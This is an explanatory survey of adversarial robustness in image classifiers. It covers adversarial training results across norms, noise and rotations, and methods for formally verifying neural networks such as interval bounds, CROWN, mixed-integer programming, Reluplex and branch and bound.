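*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one epoch of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 30 seconds with PGD training and 3 seconds with standard training. One-step methods need only two gradient passes.

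This count assumes the same network and the same number of epochs. The best CIFAR-10 networks trained for the equivalent of 10,000 epochs, 50 times as many as Hou and Liu used. Adversarial training doesn't make a given network slower to use once it's trained, but the most robust networks are large, so they need more computation for every image.

### Uneven robustness across classes

Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes. For example, an average of 50% could mean 50% for every class, or 80% for half of them and 20% for the rest. In the second case, an attacker who can choose the target would pick the weak classes.

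The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes studies that found differences between classes in both clean and robust accuracy, specifically in adversarially trained networks. One of these studies found that adjusting the class weights in the loss during training, to give weaker classes more weight, lowered overall performance. Yang and colleagues point out that a network can do very badly on a rare class without much effect on its average accuracy, and suggest requiring good accuracy on each class separately.

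### Changes larger than the training limit

Robustness declines steadily beyond the training limit. These are Hou and Liu's results for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD:

| Training limit | Tested at 1/255 | Tested at 2/255 | Tested at 4/255 | Tested at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (standard training) | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
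| 4/255 | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Against attacks limited to 4/255, training at 4/255 gives almost the same accuracy as training at 8/255. It also gives better clean accuracy, but it loses 6.5 points if the attacker uses the 8/255 limit. Anyone deploying a network therefore has to guess the attacker's limit in advance.

Hou and Liu tried to avoid this choice with a network that takes the expected limit as an additional input and adjusts its internal values to match. It had 93.9% clean accuracy with the input set for no attack and 45.2% robust accuracy with the input set to 8/255. In practice, the defender rarely knows whether to expect an attack. With the input fixed at 8/255, clean accuracy fell to 87.4%, still better than the 84.1% from ordinary PGD training.

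### Other norms

An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the changes to an image. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ1 limit of 12 lets an attacker change 12 of the 3,072 colour values from 0 to 1. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, the attacker can't do this but can make a much larger total change spread over the whole image.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* compares CIFAR-10 networks under attacks in three norms. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if every attack in all three norms fails.

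| Training attacks | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| all three norms | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

ℓ∞ training gave good protection against small ℓ2 changes but very little against ℓ1 changes. On MNIST, an ℓ∞-trained network scored 90.3% at its own limit of 0.3 but only 13.6% at an ℓ2 limit of 2 and 4.2% at an ℓ1 limit of 10.

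The network in the last row was trained with multi steepest descent. At each attack step, this method computes a candidate move for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. It did better than two simpler methods that run a separate attack for each norm. Training on all the resulting examples gave 40.6% accuracy against all three norms, and training on only the worst one gave 34.9%.

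On CIFAR-10, training against all three norms lowered clean accuracy by only 2.2 points and ℓ∞ robustness by only 2.7 points. On MNIST, the same method raised accuracy against all three from 3.7% to 58.4% but lowered ℓ∞ accuracy from 90.3% to 62.7%.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that such a conflict is sometimes unavoidable, using the same kind of example as Tsipras and colleagues. An ℓ1 attacker with a limit of 2 can turn the strong feature from 1 to −1. Reversing the means of all 900 weak features would take 0.2 for each, or 180 in total, so the weak features are the safe ones against this attacker. An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.2 can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. No classifier can average better than 50% accuracy over these two attacks, which is no better than guessing.

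Running a separate attack for each norm also takes more computation. Three ten-step attacks need 31 gradient passes per batch, while one needs 11. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes saving computation by picking one type of attack at random each time, or by more often picking the types the network handles worst. Another way is to start from a network that is already robust in one norm. According to *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), earlier work found that brief further training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks was enough to cover ℓ2 as well.

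### Rotation, blur and physical changes

Rotating a picture slightly can change many pixels by far more than 8/255, even though people hardly notice. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker choose the worst combination of a rotation of up to 30 degrees and a shift of up to 3 pixels. A standard CIFAR-10 network kept 5.9% accuracy under this attack. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack but only about 9% under rotations and shifts. Training on rotations and shifts instead gave about 83% accuracy under those changes and 0% under the ℓ∞ attack.

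Training on both rotations and pixel changes gave 65.7% accuracy against an attacker who could use either, fairly close to the 71.0% that was the most one could expect if the two kinds of robustness didn't conflict. But when the attacker combined a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes, accuracy fell to 56.0%. On MNIST, combining the attacks in the same way lowered it from 83.8% to 62.6%. Training against individual attacks therefore doesn't protect a model as well against combinations of them.

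Protection against changes left out of training is also poor on larger images. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built new attacks for ImageNet and found that existing defences gave little robustness to them. *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) found that adversarial training didn't carry over to elastic distortion or to covering part of the image on datasets with very similar classes, such as models of car. *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (2020) cites an earlier finding that an adversarially trained network does no better than a standard one against blur and other everyday changes. In its own experiments, training on elastic distortions helped against most of the other changes tested, which suggests a partial remedy.

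Physical attacks, such as a sticker on a road sign, also fall outside the usual threat model. A sticker changes the pixels in a small patch by much more than 8/255, so there is no good reason to expect ℓ∞ training to protect against it. The poor results under ℓ1 attacks, which also concentrate large changes in a few places, make protection even less likely.

### Random noise

Most noise in practice doesn't come from an attacker. Zhang and colleagues found that PGD training also makes a network much less likely to change its answer when the noise is random. When they added uniform noise of up to 0.08 to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images, a PGD-trained ResNet-18 kept the right answer 97.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% for a standard network.

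But these figures count only images that the network classified correctly without noise, which hides the loss of clean accuracy. Multiplying them by clean accuracy gives a rough share of all test images that each network gets right:

| Training | No noise | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.08 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
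| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

On this measure, the standard network does better than the PGD-trained one when the noise is small, and training on Gaussian noise is at least as good as PGD training at every level shown. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, the PGD-trained network beats the standard one by 76.7% to 65.8%. At least for people who expect only noise, the table is a good reason to doubt Zhang and colleagues' tentative suggestion that adversarial training may leave little practical need for separate methods to handle random changes. Training on one random sample per image is also ten times faster than PGD training, but it gives no real protection against an attacker. The network trained on uniform noise scored 0.0% under AutoAttack, while the PGD-trained one scored 46.3%.

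### Language models

The ℓ∞ threat model doesn't carry over to text, because nobody can change every word by a tiny amount. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, but most points near a word's embedding don't correspond to any word, and swapping a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers therefore often perturb the words themselves. Hou and Liu trained BERT, a small language model by current standards, to sort news articles by topic, and tested it with an attack that replaces words with similar ones. They limited how much a replacement's embedding could differ from the original's. At the loosest limit, accuracy under attack was 7.9% with standard training and 23.3% with adversarial training at that limit, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.2% to 93.1%. These figures measure whether a classifier still picks the right topic, so they may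 not carry over to large models that write text, where a failure can be any harmful answer.

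## How can a program prove that no adversarial example exists?

A thorough attack can miss an adversarial example even on a small network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show this with a handwritten eight from the MNIST test set and a perturbation limit of 0.1. They ran 200 steps of PGD with 10 random restarts, and the network still classified the worst image that PGD found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image within the limit that the network classified as a two.

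Gowal and colleagues suggest two reasons for the miss. The error lay in a corner of the allowed region, and PGD can bounce between the edges without reaching a corner if its steps are too large. Over much of the region, the gradient also pointed away from the error. Such misses seem to be rare. Another network trained in the same way got 2.11% of test digits wrong under PGD, and an exact verifier put the error rate at no more than 2.23%, so PGD missed at most 12 images in 10,000. (The training of both networks used a verifier's bounds instead of PGD.)

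### The verification question

Let x be an image of class y, and let z_y and z_j be the logits for the correct class and for some other class j. The difference z_y − z_j is the margin over class j, and the network prefers y to j as long as the margin is positive. The network is therefore robust at x if

min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ z_y(x + δ) − z_j(x + δ) ] > 0 for every class j other than y.

With ten classes, that makes nine minimisation problems per image.

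A verifier computes a lower bound on each minimum. If all the bounds are positive, there is no adversarial example, even if the bounds are far from exact.

A tiny example will help to compare the methods. Suppose a network has a single input x, which the attacker can set anywhere between −1 and 1, and its margin is

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

At most one of the two ReLUs is positive at a time, and their sum is |x|. The true minimum is therefore 0.5, at x = 1 and x = −1, so the network is robust.

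### Soundness, completeness and the worst case

A verifier is sound if the network is robust whenever the verifier reports that it is. It is complete if, given enough time, it reports robustness whenever the network is robust. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that completeness alone is easy to achieve. A program could run PGD and report "robust" whenever the attack failed. It would report "robust" for every robust image, but also for some images with adversarial examples that PGD missed.

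Useful verifiers are sound, but not all of them are complete. An incomplete verifier sometimes has to answer "unknown". A complete one also answers "unknown" when it runs out of time, but a longer time limit may then produce a definite answer.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying ReLU networks is an NP-complete problem. This means that a claimed counterexample is quick to check, by running the network on it, but that finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can test a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

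1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

For each clause in the puzzle, the network computes a value that is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. It adds up these values, and the total can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. Additional ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A complete verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

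The running time of the known complete methods can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real networks are much easier to verify. NP-completeness also doesn't rule out a verifier that is sound and always fast but sometimes returns "unknown".

### Interval arithmetic

The fastest method computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. The pixels start with ranges of x − ε to x + ε. For a layer with weights W and constants b, it is convenient to describe each range by its centre and its radius (half its width):

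new centre = W · centre + b
new radius = |W| · radius

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so the program applies it to both ends of the range. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

In the example, x and −x both range from −1 to 1, so each ReLU ranges from 0 to 1. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to rule out an adversarial example. The margin could only be that low if x were 1 and −1 at once, but intervals don't capture how units depend on each other. The ranges are exact for the weighted sums in the first layer, because an attacker can change each pixel independently, but they usually become looser with each later layer.

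Gowal and colleagues avoid some of this loss at the last layer by subtracting the formulas for the logits before computing any ranges. Suppose a unit h ranges from 0 to 1, the correct logit is 2 + h and the wrong one is 1.5 + h. Their separate ranges are 2 to 3 and 1.5 to 2.5, which allow a margin as low as −0.5. Subtracting the formulas first cancels h and gives a margin of exactly 0.5.

### Linear relaxation

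Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, a method that keeps track of some of these dependencies. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. A ReLU whose input can't change sign is already linear and needs no approximation.

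CROWN works backwards from the margin. It replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with its lower line if the ReLU's weight is positive and with its upper line if the weight is negative. This gives a lower bound on the margin that is a linear function of the layer before, and CROWN repeats the replacement until the bound depends only on the pixels. The bound's minimum over the allowed region is then easy to compute, because it occurs where every pixel has moved by ε against the sign of its weight.

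In the example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for ReLU(x) and (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x). They add up to 1 for every x, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which proves robustness. Here the bound is exact. Zhang and colleagues computed a bound for a network of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent to raise the bound. The bound remains valid because any slope between 0 and 1 can be used.

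CROWN can still fail on a robust network. Consider a harder margin with two more ReLUs:

0.75 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(−2x − 1).

The true minimum is 0.25, at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. The upper lines for the first two ReLUs still add up to 1. At x = 0, the inputs of the last two are both −1, so their lower lines are at or below zero there. Whatever slopes the program uses, its bound is at most 0.75 − 1 = −0.25.

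### Mixed-integer programming

A ReLU is linear once the sign of its input is fixed. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use this to give an exact description of a network. For each ReLU whose sign is uncertain, they add a variable a that must be 0 or 1. In the original example, the output y of ReLU(x) satisfies

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
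- y ≤ a
- y ≤ x + 1 − a
- a is 0 or 1.

If a is 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal x, and the first then requires x to be at least 0. If a is 0, the first and third force y to be 0, and the second requires x to be at most 0. These are the two cases of a ReLU. For a general input range from l to u, the third and fourth constraints become y ≤ u · a and y ≤ x − l(1 − a). The other ReLU has its own 0-or-1 variable and a copy of the constraints with −x in place of x. A standard solver can then minimise 1.5 − y₁ − y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are the two outputs, and finds that the minimum is exactly 0.5.

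The solver usually doesn't have to try every combination of zeros and ones. It can first let the variable a take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the third and fourth constraints then gives 2y ≤ x + 1, which is CROWN's upper line. The solver starts from this linear relaxation and fixes variables at 0 or 1 only where the relaxation is too loose.

Tight ranges l and u make verification much faster because they leave fewer ReLUs whose input has an uncertain sign. Tjeng and colleagues compute ranges with interval arithmetic first, and use a slower method only for ReLUs whose input sign is still uncertain. On an MNIST network with ε = 0.1, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average. When they computed the ranges for all possible images instead of only those within ε, the average was 58 seconds.

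The verifier could handle some networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, it found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest. Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack were therefore both 95.62%, which is the network's true robust accuracy.

### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues instead extended the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints. Simplex starts from a trial value for each variable and repeatedly corrects values that break a constraint. Their verifier, Reluplex, treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, so the output can temporarily differ from what the ReLU would compute. It then corrects these mismatches one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its positive and negative cases only after that ReLU has needed several corrections (five in their experiments).

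Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with the same two ReLUs as the original example. In terms of the margin, the question is whether any x between 0 and 1 gives a margin of 1 or less, which requires the two outputs to add up to at least 0.5. Reluplex searches as follows:

1. Start with every variable at 0. The total is too small, so raise it to 0.5.
2. The total must equal the sum of the outputs, so raise the first ReLU's output to 0.5.
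3. That ReLU's input is still 0, so raise it to 0.5 as well.
4. This input is x itself, so x becomes 0.5 and the second ReLU's input becomes −0.5. Its output is already 0, as it should be.

The search ends with x = 0.5, and it needed no splits.

To prove robustness over the whole range from −1 to 1, Reluplex must show that the margin is always positive. A margin of 0 or less would require the outputs to add up to at least 1.5. Each output is at most 1, so each would have to be at least 0.5. But when a ReLU's output is positive, its input equals its output, so x and −x would both have to be at least 0.5, which is impossible. Reluplex derives bounds like these during its search, so it can finish this proof without a split too.

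The main test of Reluplex used 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each had 300 ReLUs, so trying every combination of signs would have meant about 10⁹⁰ cases. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. Even so, proving one property took about four and a half days in total for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, notes that delaying the splits does not remove the exponential worst case. Tjeng and colleagues later found that their integer programs were 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding minimum distortions.

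### Branch and bound

The best current verifiers combine linear relaxation with splitting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe the general method, known as branch and bound:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole allowed region. If it is positive, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise, choose a ReLU whose input can have either sign and divide the region into a part where the input is at least 0 and a part where it is negative.
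3. Compute a new lower bound for each part. A part with a positive bound needs no more work.
4. Split the remaining parts again on other ReLUs, until every part has a positive bound or the program finds an adversarial example.

Each split makes one ReLU linear, so the bounds tend to improve. Once the program has split every uncertain ReLU, the network is linear in each part and the bounds are exact, so the method is complete.

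In the original example, even interval arithmetic can prove robustness after a single split on the sign of x. Where x is at least 0, the first ReLU equals x and the second is 0, so the margin is 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. The margin is also at least 0.5 where x is negative, so the split raises the interval bound from −0.5 to 0.5.

The harder example needs both techniques. Where x is at least 0, ReLU(x) equals x, and ReLU(−x) and ReLU(−2x − 1) are both 0. Only ReLU(2x − 1) is still uncertain, and a lower line with slope 1/2 shows that it is at least x − 0.5. The margin is therefore at least 0.75 − x + x − 0.5 = 0.25. By symmetry, the same bound holds where x is at most 0. A verifier can often finish with far fewer splits than the worst case because one split can settle several ReLUs, as it settled three of the four in each half here. How many ReLUs are uncertain at the start depends heavily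 on the network and its training.

Splits on ReLUs deep inside a network are harder to use. A condition such as z ≥ 0 on a hidden unit doesn't translate into a simple range for each pixel, and plain CROWN can't include it. Earlier verifiers passed such conditions to linear programming solvers, which are slow and hard to run on GPUs. β-CROWN instead subtracts βz from the margin, with β ≥ 0. Where z ≥ 0, this can't raise the margin, so a lower bound on the result over the whole region is also a lower bound on the original margin in that part.

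For example, suppose the margin is x + 0.25, and a split has restricted x to values of at least 0. A program that ignored the split would use x = −1 and get a bound of −0.75. Setting β = 1 changes the expression to x + 0.25 − x, which gives a bound of 0.25. The program improves β and the slopes α together by gradient ascent. Wang and colleagues report that this made branch and bound up to 1,000 times faster than versions based on linear programming.

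Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, won the annual verification competition in 2021 and again this year. This year it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for the other 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

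One deliberately simple entry ran PGD to look for a counterexample, tried CROWN and α-CROWN if that failed, and never split a ReLU. It settled 1,551 problems, about half as many as the winner did. The competition's problems also include aircraft controllers and malware detectors, and the organisers cap the total time for each set of problems, so settling 94% of them doesn't mean that α,β-CROWN can settle 94% of images for any given classifier.

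### Measuring minimum adversarial distortion

A verifier checks whether an adversarial example exists within one perturbation limit. Repeating the check with binary search over the limit can measure the minimum adversarial distortion. This works because each allowed region contains every smaller one, so if no adversarial example exists within 0.1, none exists within 0.05.

Carlini and colleagues began each search with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit equal to the distance of an adversarial example that an attack had found. They ran Reluplex at the midpoint. A proof raised the lower limit to the midpoint, and a counterexample reduced the upper limit. They repeated this until the two limits were less than 0.001 apart.

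Suppose the attacker in the original example can move x from 0 by up to ε, and an attack has found an error at x = 1.8. The first midpoint is 0.9, where the smallest margin is 0.6, so the verifier finds a proof. It also finds a proof at the next midpoint, 1.35. At 1.575 it finds a counterexample, so the minimum distortion is between 1.35 and 1.575. After 11 runs, the limits are less than 0.001 apart and enclose the true value of 1.5.

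Starting from a good attack saves time because it takes fewer runs and avoids large regions, which tend to be the slowest to verify. For one input to an aircraft network, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness at a limit of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

With an incomplete verifier, the search gives only a lower bound on the minimum distortion, because a result of "unknown" doesn't show that an adversarial example exists. In the example, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 2ε on the margin, so it can prove robustness only for ε below 0.75, half the true minimum distortion. If a complete verifier runs out of time, its result is also inconclusive, and the search leaves a wider gap between the lower and upper bounds on the minimum distortion.

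### What a proof does not cover

Each proof covers one image and the allowed changes to it. Proofs for 60% of 10,000 test images are good evidence that about 60% of new images of the same kind are also provably robust, with a sampling error of about one percentage point. This statistical estimate may be badly wrong for images from another camera or another country. For a new image without a label, a verifier can prove that the network gives the same answer under all the allowed changes, but not that the answer is right.

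Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once. They gave the verifier two copies of the network with slightly different inputs and asked whether the outputs could differ by more than a set amount. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region of inputs. The method worked only on small networks.

A proof also covers only its stated threat model. Verifiers can handle more than changes in pixel brightness, and this year's competition included problems about tiny camera movements. But each kind of change needs its own proof, and somebody has to express the change as mathematical constraints. That is hard for stickers, weather or anything else without a precise definition.

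Rounding errors are a less obvious gap, because the methods above treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, because single precision can't store 2²⁴ + 1. The order also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both. Different processors add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

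This creates two problems. First, rounding inside the verifier can make its answer wrong. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error in Reluplex but said that this didn't guarantee soundness. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) constructs adversarial images that exploit such errors. It also shows that someone who can choose a network's weights can make CROWN give wrong results.

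The other problem is that the network people run is not exactly the one in the proof, which would be true even if the verifier made no rounding errors. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and change their answers accordingly. None of the verifiers they tested gave correct bounds for these networks. For an honestly trained classifier, rounding probably matters only when the margin is extremely close to zero. It matters more when someone may have tampered with the network. Networks that use fixed-point numbers, whose rounding error has a known limit, can avoid the problem.

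Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for them with 26 networks that contain 206 planted counterexamples, all chosen to be hard for attacks to find. A verifier that reports "robust" in one of these cases must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. In this year's competition, α,β-CROWN had one answer marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require verifiers to output their proofs, so that a separate program can check them.

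## Do proofs confirm that adversarial training makes networks more robust?

Proofs confirm that adversarial training makes networks more robust, but only for small networks and mostly for small sets of images. In the first test, in 2017, adversarial training moved the nearest adversarial examples about four times further away. Later work found similar or larger gains on other MNIST networks. It also proved some gain on pictures of clothing, traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs, though often without showing how much.

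### The first proof

Carlini and colleagues compared a standard MNIST network with a copy trained with PGD. The network was tiny, with three layers of 24 hidden units and about 20,000 weights, but classified 97% of digits correctly. For each of ten test images, they looked for the smallest ℓ∞ change that would switch the network's answer to each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 cases per network.

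Each search began with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

distance(x, x′) + c · max(0, highest other logit − target logit).

The second term is zero once the network gives the target answer, and until then it pushes the image towards that answer. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. Reluplex then narrowed the distance by binary search. If it ran out of time before reaching the minimum, Carlini and colleagues recorded the closest adversarial example found by then.

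| Cases | Network | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, after Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 solved for both networks | Standard | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| 35 solved for both networks | Adversarially trained | 0.180 | 0.165 |
| 38 solved | Standard | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 81 solved | Adversarially trained | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| All 90 | Standard | 0.063 | 0.061 |
| All 90 | Adversarially trained | 0.219 | 0.203 |

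The first two rows show the main result. On the 35 cases that Reluplex solved for both networks, the mean minimum distortion rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. (The paper calls this a 423% improvement, but the new distance is 423% of the old one, an increase of 323%.) No future attack can change these figures, because Reluplex proved that no closer adversarial examples exist for those targets. According to Carlini and colleagues, this was the first proof of increased robustness for a defence that was not designed with proofs in mind.

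In 7 of the 35 cases, the nearest adversarial example was closer after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average. This can happen because training minimises the average loss over all images, which doesn't guarantee an improvement for any particular one.

### Did the network only learn to resist the attack?

A network can learn to resist the attack used in training while adversarial examples closer to the original input remain, as happens in one-step training. An attack may then find only distant adversarial examples, even though the distance to the nearest one has hardly changed.

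Carlini and colleagues found no sign that adversarial training with PGD mainly makes adversarial examples harder to find. If it did, Reluplex should have improved on the Carlini–Wagner attack's distance by much more for the adversarially trained network than for the standard one. On the 35 shared cases, the improvement was 11.2% for the adversarially trained network and 12.3% for the standard one. This comparison is little guide to how PGD itself would have done, since the network was trained against PGD and tested with a different attack. But the true minimum distance rose, which is enough to show that the network learned more than how to resist PGD.

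They also took the small gap as support for the conjecture that first-order attacks are "universal". That conclusion seems too strong, because the gap averaged 12% but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result. For one image of a 9, the gap on the adversarially trained network ranged from 21% to 47% across targets. The network is also far smaller than the ones the conjecture is about.

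### What the unfinished cases change

Reluplex solved only 38 of the 90 cases for the standard network. In those cases, the closest adversarial example was 0.038 away on average. In the 52 unfinished cases, the closest known adversarial example was about 0.078 away on average, as calculated from the table. The solved cases were therefore mostly ones in which the standard network was especially weak, which left more room for improvement. An improvement factor calculated from them may well be too high.

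Over all 90 cases, the mean distances are 0.061 and 0.203, a factor of 3.3. This comparison avoids the selection, but it is also inexact because both means include unfinished searches, for which the recorded distance is only an upper bound. The true factor could be higher or lower.

The published averages still give a guaranteed minimum for the improvement. For the adversarially trained network, the distances in the 81 solved cases add up to 81 × 0.193, or about 15.6. Even if the other nine distances were zero, the mean over all 90 would be about 0.174. The standard network's mean can't be more than 0.061. The true factor may therefore differ from 4.2, but adversarial training increased the mean distance on these 90 cases by a factor of at least 2.8, whatever the unfinished searches would have found.

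The small sample is a more serious problem. The 90 cases are not independent tests, because they come from only ten images, and Carlini and colleagues noticed that when the attack did badly for one target, it often did badly for other targets of the same image. They also tested only one network of each kind, so we can't tell how much the result would vary with different random starting weights. They accept that their results hold only for the networks and inputs they tested, and say that how to choose a representative set of images is an open question.

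The averages also give all nine wrong answers equal weight, while an attacker who will accept any error needs only the nearest one. Suppose an image has one wrong answer at a distance of 0.03 and eight at 0.05. If training moves the eight to 0.20 and leaves the first where it is, the mean distance almost quadruples, but the image is no safer against this attacker. The published averages don't show whether this happened for any images.

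Carlini and colleagues also tried the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes to all the pixels. Reluplex can handle the absolute values because |x| = ReLU(2x) − x, but this adds a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels to a network that has only 72. Reluplex solved 6 of the 90 cases for the standard network and 64 for the adversarially trained one. The distance to the closest known adversarial example averaged 7.49 for the standard network and 8.13 for the adversarially trained one, a difference of less than 10%. That would fit the results of attacks on networks with ℓ∞ training, which have found weak protection in ℓ1. But with 84 standard cases unfinished, it doesn't prove whether the training improves ℓ1 robustness, and Carlini and colleagues drew no conclusion from it.

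### Can a small test say anything about large networks?

Certified defences, which come with a proof, worked only on small networks at the time. Carlini and colleagues proposed using verifiers to test any defence, by applying it to a network small enough to verify and checking whether it increases the minimum distortion. They argued that a defence that fails on large datasets will probably also fail on a small one, where a verifier can detect the failure. If a defence passes, people can use it on large networks with more confidence, though still without a proof.

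A sensible way to catch defences that merely confuse attacks is to compare the distance to the adversarial examples an attack finds with the true minimum distance. If the attack's examples get farther away but the true minimum doesn't rise, the defence has failed, and no one needs a stronger attack to show it. But the method doesn't cover every defence, since a verifier for a fixed ReLU network can't directly handle a defence that adds random noise to each input.

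It is less clear that success carries over to larger problems. A defence could pass on MNIST for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. For example, the threshold filters in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network would be of little use on colour photographs. A good defence might also fail a small test because it needs a bigger network, as PGD training itself failed on Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks.

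For PGD training, the proof and the attacks support each other. The proof shows that the training made at least one small network more robust, and years of attacks on much larger networks have failed to eliminate the gain.

### Exact error rates

Tjeng and colleagues measured robustness at a fixed perturbation limit instead of measuring the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Their integer-programming verifier could check all 10,000 MNIST test images on networks much larger than the one Reluplex had handled. Two of these networks were trained with PGD and a penalty on large weights, which pushes many weights towards zero.

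The first was a fully connected network with two layers of 200 units. It misclassified 4.02% of unaltered digits. PGD raised its error to 9.03% at ε = 0.1. The verifier showed that the exact error was 9.74% by finding, for every image, either an adversarial example or a proof that none existed. The best earlier verifier could only show that the error was no more than 15.41%. The full check took about ten hours on eight processor cores, about as long as training the network on one GPU.

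The second was a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, and the verifier often reached its limit of 20 minutes per image. PGD found an error of 4.10%. The verifier raised this to 4.21% and proved that the true figure is no more than 7.21%, which leaves 3% of the images undecided. The MNIST classifier from the previous section, whose exact error is 4.38%, has the same architecture but was trained with a verifier's bounds instead of attacks. Its error is inside the range for the PGD-trained network, so the proofs don't settle which of the two is more robust.

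Tjeng and colleagues found that these networks' accuracy under PGD attack was close to their true robust accuracy. It was too high by 0.71 percentage points for the fully connected network and by between 0.11 and 3.11 points for the convolutional one. They did not verify versions of the networks trained in the standard way, so their results don't directly measure the gain from adversarial training.

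### Adversarial examples that PGD misses

PGD missed more adversarial examples when the limit was larger. The evidence comes from four convolutional networks with certified training, which are much easier to verify. The first is the existing classifier with an exact error of 4.38%, and Tjeng and colleagues trained the other three for larger limits. They found the exact error of each network at its own limit. The last column gives the share of images for which PGD found no adversarial example, counting only images that have one and that the network classifies correctly when unaltered.

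| Limit ε | Error on unaltered digits | Error under PGD | Exact error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
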